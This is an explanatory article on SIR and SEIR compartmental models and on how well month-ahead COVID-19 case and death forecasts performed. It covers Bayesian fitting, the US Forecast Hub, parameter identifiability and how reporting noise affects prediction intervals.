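# How reliable were month-ahead COVID-19 forecasts from compartmental models?

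## Compartmental models and what a month-ahead forecast claims

A compartmental model of an epidemic divides a population into groups, such as people who can still catch the disease, people who can pass it on and people who have recovered, and specifies the rates at which people move between them. Epidemiologists usually write the model as ordinary differential equations (ODEs), one per group, each describing how fast the size of that group changes over time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams fitted such models to published case counts from US health departments and ran them forward to make forecasts, usually for up to four weeks ahead.

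Compartmental modelling is about a century old. *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic* (Zelner, Riou and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Ronald Ross's work on malaria. Ross called infection a "dependent happening", meaning that its frequency depends on how many people already have the disease. Kermack and McKendrick later turned this idea into a system of differential equations that many COVID-19 models still build on.

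### The SIR and SEIR equations

The system goes by the name SIR, for susceptible, infectious and recovered. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, write it as follows:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

S, I and R are the numbers of people in the three groups at time t. N is the total population, which stays constant, and S + I + R = N. The transmission rate, β (beta), sets how fast infectious people infect susceptible ones. The recovery rate, γ (gamma), is 0.2 per day if people stay infectious for five days on average.

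The term βSI/N is the number of new infections per day. It appears twice because everyone who leaves S enters I. Each infectious person would infect β people a day if everyone were susceptible, but only a fraction S/N still is, so the actual number is βS/N. This assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which isn't true in any US state. Modellers can relax the assumption by splitting each group by age or place, but then they have more parameters to estimate.

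Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people whom one infectious person infects when the whole population is susceptible. Once some people are immune, the number that matters is the reproduction number under current conditions, R = R0 × S/N. (It shares its letter with the recovered group and nothing else.) Huang and Morris rearrange the second equation to bring it out:

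dI/dt = (R0 × S/N − 1) × γI

The number of infectious people therefore grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If β is 0.3 per day and γ is 0.2 per day, R0 is 1.5. The number of infectious people at first doubles about every seven days, then starts to fall once a third of the population is no longer susceptible.

With a constant β, only the loss of susceptible people can end a wave, which is a poor description of 2020. Zelner and colleagues point out that R depends on how infectious each contact is and how often contacts happen. Both can change within weeks when people stay at home or a new variant arrives, so a modeller may let β vary over time. The same paper warns that analysts estimate R from surveillance data and do not observe it directly.

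The SEIR model adds an exposed group, E, for people who carry the virus but cannot yet pass it on. The equation for S keeps its form, as does the one for R, and the middle of the system becomes:

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

Here σ (sigma) is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, so 1/σ is the average wait before they do. R0 is still the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate, as *The basic reproduction number of COVID-19 across Africa* confirms for the same system, but adding the exposed group slows early growth. With β at 0.3 and γ at 0.2, an average wait of four days increases the early doubling time from about seven days to about fourteen.

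The effect also works in the other direction, which matters more for forecasting. Suppose a state's cases double every seven days. That growth implies an R0 of 1.5 in the SIR model with γ at 0.2, and 2.1 in the SEIR model with the four-day wait. Both models match the rise so far, but if β stays constant, the SIR wave peaks when a third of the population is no longer susceptible, and the SEIR wave peaks when just over half is. The data up to the forecast date may do little to distinguish the two models.

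COVID-19 models often added compartments for people without symptoms and for quarantined, vaccinated or hospitalized people. A system of ODEs with fixed parameters and a fixed starting point produces a single smooth curve regardless of how many compartments it has, so the forecaster has to add something to express uncertainty.

### Infections and reported cases

The models compute infections, which nobody counts directly. Health departments publish reported incidence, the number of new cases reported in a day or a week. According to Zelner and colleagues, some infected people develop symptoms after an incubation period, some of those seek care, some of those get a test and a diagnosis, and some of the diagnoses reach the authorities. Reported cases are therefore fewer than infections and lag behind them.

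So a model also needs a link from infections to reported cases before it can be compared with data. A simple version starts from a running total of infections, C. *Mathematical models to characterize the early phase of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which concerns New Mexico, adds this total to the SIR system with the equation dC/dt = βSI/N. The increase in C over a week is that week's new infections. Multiplying this increase by the share of infections that end up in the counts (the ascertainment, here p) and shifting the result by the typical reporting delay gives the model's expected number of reported cases.

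Estimates of p for the United States are low and vary across states and over time. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states* estimates that 22.4% of infections had been reported by January 1, 2021. In March to May 2020, the median state reported 13.2% of its infections, with a range across states from 3.2% to 39.7%. From September to the end of the year, the national figure fluctuated between 24% and 35%. Only three states reported more than half of their infections at any point in 2020. These figures depend on an assumed infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, and assuming a higher rate raises the estimates of p. *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence* used a different method and estimated that about one in three infections was reported in a typical state at the end of 2020.

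A constant p would do little harm to an estimate of growth, since reported cases would double whenever infections doubled. Some early analyses of the Wuhan outbreak relied on this assumption by taking reported counts at face value, according to Zelner and colleagues. But when a state goes from detecting 13% of its infections to detecting 26%, its reported cases double even if infections stay level, and a team that holds p fixed will mistake better testing for faster spread.

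Even if p, the share of infections that are reported, is constant, its value affects the estimate of how many people are still susceptible. Suppose that reported cases in a state add up to 6% of the population and that recovered people stay immune. If one infection in three is reported, 18% of the population has had the virus; if 22.4% are, about 27% has. With an R0 of 1.3 under current behaviour, R is 1.07 in the first case, so infections are growing, and 0.95 in the second, so they are shrinking. In practice a team fits the transmission rate β to the recent trend, which removes much of the difference on the day of the forecast, but p still affects how soon the wave will run short of susceptible people.

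### Forecasts, horizons and projections

A forecast's horizon is the time between the date it is made and the date it is about. A prediction interval is a range that the forecaster says will contain the later observation with a given probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the reported number. Over many forecasts, a reliable forecaster's 95% intervals should have 95% coverage.

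The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) still publishes forecasts in this form. In mid-October 2026, the CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) gave a median of about 3,600 new hospital admissions nationally for the week ending October 24, with a 95% interval from 2,500 to 5,800. The interval extends twice as far above the median as below it. Hospitals had so far reported 3,800 admissions for the week ending October 10, so the median implies a small fall, but the interval also includes a rise of about 50%, which readers would miss if they saw only the median.

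Epidemiologists separate forecasts from projections. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, a forecast is an unconditional prediction of what the forecaster expects to happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held. A forecast has to allow for everything that could change the number being predicted, such as a new variant, a school closure, a holiday, or people becoming more or less careful. A forecast of reported cases also has to allow for changes in testing. According to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, forecasters usually keep to short horizons because behaviour and variants become very uncertain further out.

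At a workshop recorded in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London classed any extrapolation with constant parameters as a projection. That includes the output of a compartmental model when a team fits β to recent weeks and then holds it constant, so by his definition much of what was called forecasting was projection. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the main collection of such forecasts, explicitly asked teams for unconditional forecasts. But Cramer and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that most individual models depended on explicit or implicit assumptions about policy, behaviour and the virus. Seven of the 28 models of deaths they evaluated explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change over the forecast period. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting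 in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) counted three such models among 26 that forecast cases.

When a projection turns out wrong, the team behind it can always say that its conditions did not come about. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* excludes projections because their accuracy is much harder to assess fairly. A team that submits its curve as a forecast cannot explain a miss by pointing to unmet conditions. It may still hold β constant for its central estimate, but its interval has to be wide enough to account for weeks in which β changes.

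### Weekly cases, cumulative cases and deaths

Published tests of these models use different targets. The target may be cases or deaths, counted either weekly (those newly reported in one week) or cumulatively (all those reported since the epidemic began). A good result on one target is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

Forecast errors look smaller when measured on cumulative counts, because most of the total is already known when the forecast is made. For example, a team might forecast 80,000 new cases over four weeks in a state that already has 500,000. If 120,000 occur, the forecast has missed a third of the new cases, a serious failure for anyone planning staff or tests. Measured on the cumulative total (580,000 against 620,000), the error is about 6%. A team's four weekly uncertainty intervals also do not determine the interval for the four-week total, which depends on whether an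 error in one week tends to repeat in the next.

Deaths also differ from cases in that they typically take longer to be reported after infection, as Lopez and colleagues note. Many of the people who will die in the coming weeks are therefore already in the case counts, and 24 of the 28 models in the mortality evaluation used case data as an input. Forecasters of cases have no comparable early signal. The evaluation suggests that the lag may make deaths easier to predict, but cautions that its results "cannot speak to" performance on cases. In September 2021, Hub leaders Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) described death forecasts as reliable up to four weeks ahead and case forecasts as prone to long lapses.

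### The Forecast Hub

Much of the evidence on real-time forecasts comes from the Forecast Hub, which the Reich Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran in partnership with the CDC. The Hub began collecting forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations in April 2020 and added weekly cases in July. Any team could submit forecasts in the required format, whatever method it used. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that by May 2022 the archive held over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models. Each submission was time-stamped, so nobody could improve a forecast later without the change being visible. Each week the Hub also combined the submissions into a single ensemble forecast, which the CDC published. The Hub did not collect forecasts of cumulative cases, so evidence on that target has to come from elsewhere.

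Teams could submit case forecasts to the archive for up to eight weeks ahead and death forecasts for up to twenty, but the ensemble covered one to four weeks. Weeks ran from Sunday to Saturday. For a team that filed on Monday, October 12, 2020, "one week ahead" meant the week ending that Saturday, October 17. "Four weeks ahead" meant the week ending November 7, 28 days after the last complete week of data ended.

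Teams expressed uncertainty as quantiles. A team's 0.9 quantile is the number it estimated the later count had a 90% chance of not exceeding. Case forecasts had up to seven quantiles, at 0.025, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.975. The middle one is the median, and the others pair off into 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. Death forecasts had up to 23 quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub scored both kinds of forecast against counts that Johns Hopkins University compiled from state and local health departments. The Hub stopped producing case ensembles in February 2023 and closed to submissions in May 2024. The CDC now coordinates a hub of the same name for forecasts of hospital admissions and emergency visits.

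An archive of dated forecasts with stated uncertainty intervals makes it possible to compare compartmental models' month-ahead forecasts with what health departments later reported. The comparison can show how often and by how much the forecasts missed, and whether the intervals were wide enough to allow for those errors.

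## How the equations are fitted to case reports and run forward

Every parameter in a compartmental model must have a value before the model can produce a forecast. Case reports can supply only some of these values, so forecasters combine published estimates with a fit to the reports. Bayesian inference suits this because it yields many plausible sets of parameter values instead of a single best one, and the spread among them contributes to the width of the prediction interval.

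The forecaster begins with a prior distribution for each unknown parameter, which describes how plausible each value is before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed reports under a given set of values. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of values is in light of the reports. The whole procedure then runs as follows:

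1. Choose the compartments and write the ODEs.
2. Fix some parameters at values from published studies.
3. Write a formula for the expected number of reports and a likelihood for the actual number.
4. Estimate the remaining parameters by drawing many sets of values from the posterior.
5. For each set, solve the equations past the last data point.
6. Add random observation noise to each resulting curve.
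7. For each future date, sort the simulated counts and read off the quantiles.

With 1,000 simulated counts for a date, the 95% interval runs roughly from the 25th smallest to the 25th largest. For a weekly interval, a team adds up the daily counts within each simulation and then sorts the totals. Adding up the seven daily upper limits would make the weekly limit too high, since reports rarely come in high seven days in a row by chance.

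Solving the equations past the last data point also requires a transmission rate for future days. The likelihood only covers days with data, so the team has to assume that rate.

### Lin and colleagues: 25 equations for a metropolitan area

Lin, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Daily Forecasting of Regional Epidemics of Coronavirus Disease with Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, fitted a separate model to each of the 15 most populous US metropolitan areas and updated the fits every day. They preferred metropolitan areas to states because metropolitan boundaries follow social and economic ties, so the epidemic is more likely to affect the whole area in the same way.

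The 25 equations come from subdividing the groups of an SEIR model. Susceptible and infectious people are split into a mixing population and a protected one, which practises social distancing. The incubation period has five consecutive stages, because a single stage would make symptoms most likely to start right after infection. Other compartments hold people who never develop symptoms, people in quarantine, the severely ill, the recovered and the dead.

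Fourteen quantities have fixed values. The incubation stages last just over a day each, based on a study of 181 cases, and the share of infections without symptoms (44%) comes from the outbreak on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*. Other values are closer to guesses. According to the paper's appendix, the team "arbitrarily" assumed that distancing cuts a person's chance of infection tenfold.

That leaves seven parameters to estimate in the basic version: the date the local epidemic started, the date distancing started, the share of people who end up distancing, how quickly they start, the transmission rate within the mixing population (β), the fraction of symptomatic cases that health departments detect (f), and a noise parameter (r). For New York, with data up to June 21, 2020, the best fit had 87% of people distancing and 12% of symptomatic cases detected.

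The link to the data uses a running total, C, of people who develop symptoms outside quarantine. The expected number of reports on a given day, m, is

m = f × (C at the end of the day − C at its start)

The number of reports follows a negative binomial distribution with mean m and variance m + m²/r, so a smaller r means noisier reports. With New York's r of 12, a day with 1,000 expected reports has a standard deviation of about 290, compared with 32 under a Poisson distribution. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* shows how much assuming a Poisson distribution can narrow an interval. Lin and colleagues multiply the daily probabilities together to get the likelihood of the whole series. This treats the days as independent, so an unusually high count on Monday carries no information about Tuesday's error.

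The priors are uniform, so before fitting, every β between 0 and a million per day is equally plausible, as is every detected fraction between 0 and 1. Almost all the outside knowledge in the model therefore comes from the fixed values, which carry no uncertainty.

The team sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that steps through parameter values and visits those with higher posterior probability more often. The first run for an area took 600,000 steps. Later runs started from the previous day's best fit and took 400,000 steps, always using all reports since January. The published forecasts extended 14 days past the last report.

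A single level of distancing did not fit every area. In Phoenix, reported cases began to exceed the 97.5th percentile of the next-day forecast on consecutive days, which should almost never happen if the model still holds. The team then allowed a second distancing period, which added three parameters: its start date, its level of distancing and the speed of the change. In the new fit, the share of people distancing in Phoenix fell from about 49% to about 38%, starting around May 24, 2020. The run of high reports after that date began on June 2, so the warning came about nine days after the change.

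To avoid adding periods that the data did not support, the team compared the one-period and two-period versions on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which measure how well a model fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. They used the second period only if it improved both scores by more than 10 points. In the appendix, which uses data up to June 26, the second period improved the scores for Phoenix by 66 and 58 points, well above the threshold. For Dallas it improved them by 18 and 9.4, narrowly missing the threshold on the Bayesian criterion. The best fit for Dallas has 52% of people distancing with one period and 41% by the end with two, which would lead to quite different forecasts. The team's interval comes entirely from the chosen version, even when the choice is close.

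After the forecast date, the model holds the target level of distancing and the detected fraction constant. Effective transmission can still change for a while, because people approach the target gradually. At New York's fitted speed, about 63% of the remaining gap closes in ten days.

### MechBayes: a transmission rate that changes every day

Gibson, Reich and Sheldon (2020), in *Real-Time Mechanistic Bayesian Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, took the opposite approach, with few compartments and a very flexible transmission rate. Their system, MechBayes, submitted forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead to the Forecast Hub from May 2020, with a separate fit for each state. The equations for S, E and I are those of the SEIR model, except that β has a new value each day. People then leave the infectious group by one of two routes:

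dR/dt = (1 − ρ)γI

dD₁/dt = ργI − λD₁

dD₂/dt = λD₁

ρ is the fraction of infected people who die. D₁ holds people who will die but are still alive, D₂ holds the dead, and 1/λ is the average time spent in D₁.

The daily transmission rate follows a random walk on a logarithmic scale:

log βₜ ~ Normal(log βₜ₋₁, 0.2)

The second number is the standard deviation, so β typically rises or falls by about 20% a day. This lets the fit adjust to lockdowns, reopenings and changes in behavior without data on when they happened.

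MechBayes uses separate negative binomial likelihoods for cases and deaths. Expected cases are the number of people who become infectious that day multiplied by a detection rate, which follows a random walk from a starting value near 30%. Expected deaths are the day's increase in D₂ multiplied by a constant reporting rate near 90%. In retrospective forecasts, Gibson and colleagues found that holding the detection rate constant raised the average error from 28 deaths to 135, compared with 38 when they ignored case data.

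Gibson and colleagues use much tighter priors than Lin and colleagues. They put the average time from infection to becoming infectious at four days and the average infectious period at two days, each with a relative uncertainty of about 10%. The infectious period is so short because people are likely to isolate once symptoms begin. The prior for the fatality rate has a mean of 1%, and the prior for the time before death is centred near 25 days. The exposed, infectious and other non-susceptible groups can each start with up to 2% of the population. Gibson and colleagues accept that many of these quantities cannot be determined from reports of cases and deaths, and say that identifying them is not their aim.

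For the forecast, they average β over the last ten days of data and hold it there. Each posterior draw has its own average, so the interval includes uncertainty about how fast the virus is spreading now, but not about how that might change. Letting the random walk continue instead would have made the forecast too uncertain to be of much use. After 28 more days at the same step size, the 95% range for β would stretch from about an eighth of its current value to eight times that value.

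Holding β constant affects death forecasts less than case forecasts because deaths lag infections. At the priors' average values the lag is 31 days, so in a flat epidemic about half of the deaths four weeks ahead would be among people already infected on the forecast date. Nearly all of the cases four weeks ahead would come from infections after that date.

MechBayes also needed human oversight. When New Jersey began to include probable COVID-19 deaths in its totals on June 25, 2020, it reported nearly 1,600 deaths in one day, and a model with a flexible β would estimate a sharp rise in transmission from that count. The team looked for documented reporting problems such as this and spread the excess over a period chosen by judgement. A week after its first submissions of weekly deaths, the team also added a resampling step to narrow intervals that were too wide. The published intervals therefore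 reflect some human decisions as well as the posterior.

A German system also held the transmission rate constant after the last report, but forecast only three weeks ahead. In *Data-driven prediction of COVID-19 cases in Germany for decision making*, Refisch, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) fitted an SEIR model whose transmission rate follows a smooth curve with roughly one adjustable point per month. They thought the assumption of a constant future rate could not justify a much longer horizon.

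### Why fitting running totals makes intervals too narrow

Both US systems fit new cases or deaths per day. Cumulative counts rise more smoothly, but they carry each error forward. If a state reports 500 cases more than expected on March 10, the daily series is off by 500 at one point, while the cumulative series is off by 500 at that point and every later one. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number*, a study of the 2014 Ebola outbreak, points out that standard least-squares and likelihood methods are unsuitable for cumulative data because they assume independent observations. They treat the repeated error as new evidence each day.

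For example, suppose the underlying daily case rate is constant, daily reporting errors are independent and have the same variance, and an analyst has 30 days of data. Averaging the daily counts gives a good estimate of the rate and an accurate standard error. Fitting a straight line from zero through the running total gives an only slightly worse estimate, but the usual formula produces a standard error about one-eleventh of the true one. With 100 days of data, it falls to about one-twentieth.

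Published work on Ebola shows the same pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared 16 estimates of R0 for individual countries and found that the median interval was about 85% narrower for models that used cumulative counts. The comparison covers only eight publications, and their models differed in other ways, so the choice of data may not explain the whole gap. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) warned in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* that some common fitting practices can lead to "large errors that mask their own presence", because the forecasts can be wrong while confidence in them stays high.

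A team can still forecast cumulative counts by fitting its model to the daily counts, simulating future daily counts and adding them up within each simulation, as Gibson and colleagues did.

### When different parameters fit equally well

Even with a sound likelihood, case reports may not be enough to determine the parameters. When Lin and colleagues tried to estimate how well distancing protects people, weak protection for many people fitted about as well as strong protection for fewer, so they fixed the degree of protection and estimated the number of people protected.

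Uncertainty about the share of infections that are reported can affect a forecast within a month. Suppose a state's reported cases so far add up to 5% of its population, and it now reports 500 cases per 100,000 people a week. Then 10% of the population has been infected if half of infections are reported, and 25% if a fifth are. A model with a flexible β can fit the past reports under either assumption, and R can be 1.2 today in both cases. If an SIR model with an average infectious period of five days is then run forward with a constant β, daily reports after four weeks are about 2.3 times today's level if half of infections are reported, and 1.4 times if a fifth are.

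Refisch and colleagues concluded that they could not estimate the number of undetected infections from case reports alone. Gibson and colleagues reached a similar view, so they gave the detection rate a fairly strong prior. Their short-term forecasts were not sensitive to it, but they expected that to change as more of the population became immune.

*Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (Chen, Rapti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A model is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine its parameters, and practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data actually available can restrict them to a finite range.

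The SEIR model already has a structural ambiguity. The number of infectious people over time, alone, determines β but not which of the two remaining rates is σ and which is γ. In Chen and colleagues' example, with a population of 9,039, a three-day wait followed by ten infectious days produces the same curve as a ten-day wait followed by three infectious days, if the starting numbers also change. The second version has to start with about 28,000 susceptible people and minus 21,000 recovered ones, so sensible limits on the starting values rule it out. The two curves also agree on every future day, so this particular ambiguity would not harm a forecast of infectious people.

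To test how noise affects the fit, the team generated an epidemic from the same equations, added 5% random noise to the number of infectious people, and tried to recover the parameters with four common methods. They supplied the true number of susceptible people at the start to remove the structural ambiguity. With 20 days of data, all from before the peak, maximum likelihood and a closely related method predicted the rest of the epidemic very well, even though the range covering the middle half of their estimates of σ did not include the true value. Least squares and Markov chain Monte Carlo gave ranges of predictions too wide to fit on the same axes. With 30 days of data, which included the peak, all four methods gave acceptable predictions.

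In another test, the team supplied only a range, 5,000 to 9,000, for the initial number of susceptible people. The middle half of the σ estimates now missed the true value under every method, yet the predictions barely changed. Chen and colleagues call such a system "sloppy", meaning that some combinations of parameters can change a lot with little effect on the output. They found the same pattern in a larger model fitted to 90 days of simulated deaths with 30% noise, where all four methods predicted deaths reasonably well but mostly got a key rate wrong.

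So badly estimated parameters do not always mean a bad forecast. But the team knew more in these tests than a forecaster does before the peak of a real epidemic, because they fitted the same equations that had generated the data, and transmission never changed. Three of the four methods also needed the analyst to choose a noise level to produce a range, and the results varied greatly with that choice.

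Lin and colleagues checked their model by looking at the posterior for each fitted parameter. Each posterior had a single peak, which they took as a sign that the parameters were identifiable, though they had no mathematical proof. In *Bayesian Inference of State-Level COVID-19 Basic Reproduction Numbers across the United States*, Mallela, Neumann and colleagues (2022) applied the same model to all 50 states and found that β hardly depended on whether they used four, five or six months of data; the largest deviation was 12%, in Kansas. This is reassuring about β given the model's fixed values, but it doesn't test those values, seven of which enter the formula for R0 alongside β.

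### What the intervals include

A forecast can miss because the parameters are wrong, because the reports are noisy, because transmission changes after the forecast date, or because the equations leave out something important. The two US systems cover these sources of uncertainty only in part:

| Source of uncertainty | Lin and colleagues | MechBayes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters estimated from the reports | Included | Included |
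| Parameters taken from the literature | Left out (fixed values) | Included, mostly with narrow priors |
| Observation noise | Included | Included |
| Future changes in transmission | Left out, apart from the gradual approach to the last distancing level | Left out |
| Model structure | Left out | Left out |

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fixing parameters can understate the uncertainty, but say they had to because case reports could not determine every parameter. They also tried a version of the model in which infection and recovery happen to individuals at random. Its intervals for New York and Miami were wider than the past data warranted, so they kept the ODEs. That test gives little evidence of how the intervals would perform on future data, since the team ran it on the same data used for fitting.

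Forecasters can more easily account for some of the structural uncertainty. Refisch and colleagues ran several variants of their model and merged the results, so the interval widened when the variants disagreed. This method captures only the differences among the models that were built. If every variant holds β constant, they will all miss a change in behaviour.

Observation noise can partly make up for sources of error that the forecast intervals leave out. Teams estimate the noise from the differences between past reports and the fitted curve, and some of that difference comes from faults in the model. The intervals may therefore be wide enough a few days ahead, but the noise estimate helps less with weekly counts four weeks ahead. With New York's noise parameter, the standard deviation is about 29% of the expected count for a single day but only about 11% for a week, because independent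 daily errors partly cancel. By comparison, in an SIR model with a five-day infectious period, few immune people and an R of 1, a 20% rise in β just after the forecast date would roughly triple daily infections within 28 days.

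## What reporting noise does to a fit and to a forecast

Both US systems described above use a negative binomial distribution for the gap between expected and reported cases, and both treat each day's deviation as independent of the next. Much of what people call noise in case reports doesn't behave that way. It arises from how laboratories and health departments collect and publish results, and it takes at least five forms:

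| Reporting error | Random or systematic? | Effect on weekly totals |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday cycle | Systematic; repeats every seven days | Nearly cancels out |
| Delay | Systematic on average, with random variation between cases | Moves some cases into a later week |
| Backlog published on one day | Irregular; the cases are real but the date is wrong | Too high in one week, too low in earlier ones |
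| Later revision | Irregular, in either direction | Changes totals that forecasters have already used |
| Changing share of infections detected | Systematic and usually gradual | Remains in full |

### How the errors arise

Weekday cycles are the easiest form of reporting noise to see. The national series from The New York Times used by Hossain and Alam (2026) in *Fractional-Order Hybrid SIR Forecasting of COVID-19 in Bangladesh and the United States* averaged 54,943 new cases on Sundays and 111,682 on Mondays from April 2020 to January 2022. Bergman, Sella and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data*, attribute the cycle in US cases to day-to-day differences in testing, not to the way the virus spreads. Some weekly cycles in health data are real, though. For example, certain heart conditions are more common on Mondays, according to *Identification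 and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*.

The weekly cycle differs between states. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, studied 13 states that reported mostly daily. In those states, Sundays and Mondays had the smallest shares of the week's cases, and Thursdays and Fridays the largest. Most states published results a day or two late, which pushed the weekend dip into the start of the next week. The high Monday average in the national series probably comes mostly from states outside this group. Many states cut back to four or five reports a week in the first half of 2021, and a state that skips the weekend publishes three days of cases on Monday.

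Delays build up along the chain of reporting. *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* describes a chain in which laboratories and hospitals report to local health departments, which report to states, which report to the national level. In *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, Harris (2022) estimated that New York City cases in August and September 2020 were reported an average of 3.3 days after diagnosis, with 87% reported within five days.

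The effect of a delay depends on whether cases are counted by the date of the report or the date of the test. If they are counted by report date, a fixed delay moves the whole curve later and leaves its growth rate unchanged. If they are counted by test date, the counts for the most recent days are incomplete. With New York City's delays, the count for five days ago would still be 13% short and the counts for later days even more incomplete, so a level epidemic would seem to be falling until the missing cases were added. The case counts behind the Forecast Hub used the report date, according to Lopez and colleagues, so this false decline was not the main problem there.

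Backlogs and revisions are less regular. Lopez and colleagues mention health departments that uploaded large batches of cases on a single day, and Florida reported no cases on November 27, 2021. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states* points out that states often entered a revision as a one-day change in the cumulative count. Because daily counts are differences between cumulative ones, a large downward revision can produce a negative number of new cases. Hossain and Alam's national series had −23,999 new cases on June 4, 2021, while the six surrounding days averaged 15,825. Without a correction, the total for the seven days centred on June 4 would have been about 71,000 instead of about 111,000, and a model fitted to it would have wrongly estimated a sharp drop in transmission.

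The share of infections detected changes more slowly, so it is harder to notice. Suppose it rises from 24% to 35% (the national range for late 2020) over four weeks while infections stay level. Reported cases then grow by 46%. An SIR model that assumes a five-day infectious period and a constant detection rate gives an R of about 1.07 instead of 1. If few people are immune, it forecasts a further 46% rise over the next four weeks.

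Adjusting for the number of tests does not fully solve this problem. In *Machine learning mathematical models for incidence estimation during pandemics*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Mattei and colleagues (2024) studied the link between testing and detection in nine countries, not including the United States. They write the number of infections per reported case as Tⁿ, where T is the fraction of the population tested that day and n is a negative number. If n were constant, the volume of testing would be enough to convert reported cases into infections. They fitted formulas to data from August to November 2020 and tested them on the next two months. The best formula let n vary with testing and reported cases in every country except Canada, where n happened to be fairly steady during those two months. The study's infection numbers are estimates, calculated from deaths.

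### Poisson and negative binomial noise

Even without these patterns, daily counts would scatter around their expected value. If cases arrived independently of one another, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With 1,000 expected cases, the standard deviation would be about 32 and the 95% range about 938 to 1,062. The negative binomial distribution allows far more scatter because its variance is m + m²/r, where m is the mean. With the same expected count and r at 10, close to New York's 12, the standard deviation is about 318 and the 95% range about 480 to 1,710.

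Suppose a health department reports 1,300 cases on a day when the model predicts 1,000. Under the Poisson distribution, that count is more than nine standard deviations too high, so chance cannot explain it and the transmission rate or some other parameter has to change. Under the negative binomial, it is less than one standard deviation too high and barely affects the fit. A team that assumes Poisson noise when the reports are overdispersed will therefore fit its model to random variation and be too sure of the result.

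The two distributions differ much less when counts are small. With 10 expected cases and r still at 10, the standard deviation is 3.2 under the Poisson and 4.5 under the negative binomial. As counts rise, the Poisson standard deviation falls to 3% of the mean at 1,000 cases and 1% at 10,000, while the negative binomial standard deviation levels off at 32% of the mean.

No single noise distribution suits every state. In *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were*, Irons and Raftery (2024) fitted an SEIR model with added compartments for deaths to each state's 2020 reports, to estimate infections for their analysis of school closures. In Ohio and Indiana, Poisson noise was enough to give ranges that matched the scatter of the data. Most other states, including Texas and Florida, needed a negative binomial. In New York, the Poisson ranges were too narrow and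 the negative binomial ones too wide. Irons and Raftery report this when describing their model for deaths, and they use the same form for cases. Poisson noise probably has a better chance of fitting deaths than cases, because daily deaths are far fewer.

They solved this by letting r grow with the mean, to a degree estimated from the data. The options range from a constant r, which gives the usual negative binomial, to an r proportional to the mean, which makes the variance a fixed multiple of the mean. The choice matters most when forecast counts go well beyond those used for fitting. Suppose both versions have a standard deviation of 318 at 1,000 cases a day. At 10,000 a day, the standard deviation is about 3,160 with a constant r and about 1,000 with a proportional one. A team that fits its noise model to data from a quiet month could therefore make daily noise three times too large or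 too small at the peak of the next wave.

Days without a report need separate treatment. If a state with 1,000 cases a day publishes nothing over the weekend, its series shows 0, 0, 3,000. Under a negative binomial with r = 10, the probability of a zero on such a day is about 1 in 10²⁰. Even with r = 1, a zero would occur only about once in 1,000 days, and the 95% range for an ordinary day would run from 25 to about 3,700. A few false zeros can therefore make the noise estimate far too large for the rest of the series. Irons and Raftery avoid this with a zero-inflated model, which includes a separate probability that a zero is false. The model adds the cases from such days to the expected count for the next day with a proper report.

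They prefer this to smoothing the reports before fitting, which they say can give poorly calibrated prediction intervals. The reason is similar to the one for avoiding cumulative counts. In a seven-day moving average, consecutive values share six of their seven days. Smoothing makes the scatter look smaller by a factor of about 2.6 (the square root of seven) but adds no information. An analyst who estimates a constant level from a long smoothed series and treats its values as independent will get an interval that is too narrow by the same factor.

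Irons and Raftery checked their noise model on the same reports they used for fitting. Their comparison of states is good evidence about which distribution describes past reports, but it does not show how much a better distribution would improve a forecast four weeks ahead.

### How daily noise affects the fourth week

Independent daily noise, like that described by New York's noise parameter, partly cancels in weekly totals. With r at 10, it falls from 32% of the expected daily count to 12% of the expected weekly count. Weekday cycles cancel almost completely. One of Hossain and Alam's US forecasts missed daily reports by 67% on average and seven-day totals by 16%.

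Treating the weekday cycle as random scatter makes forecast intervals for weekly totals too wide. Suppose the cycle makes daily counts vary by 30% around their average and there is no other noise. The weekly total then has no noise, but a model with independent daily noise of 30% gives it a standard deviation of about 11% of its average. An unmodelled weekday cycle is therefore a poor explanation for intervals that are too narrow.

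An error in the growth rate does not cancel out over a week, because it shifts every day's forecast in the same direction. If a model's growth rate is two percentage points a day too high, its forecast is 55% too high on the first day of the fourth week and 75% too high on the last, and the total for that week is about 65% too high.

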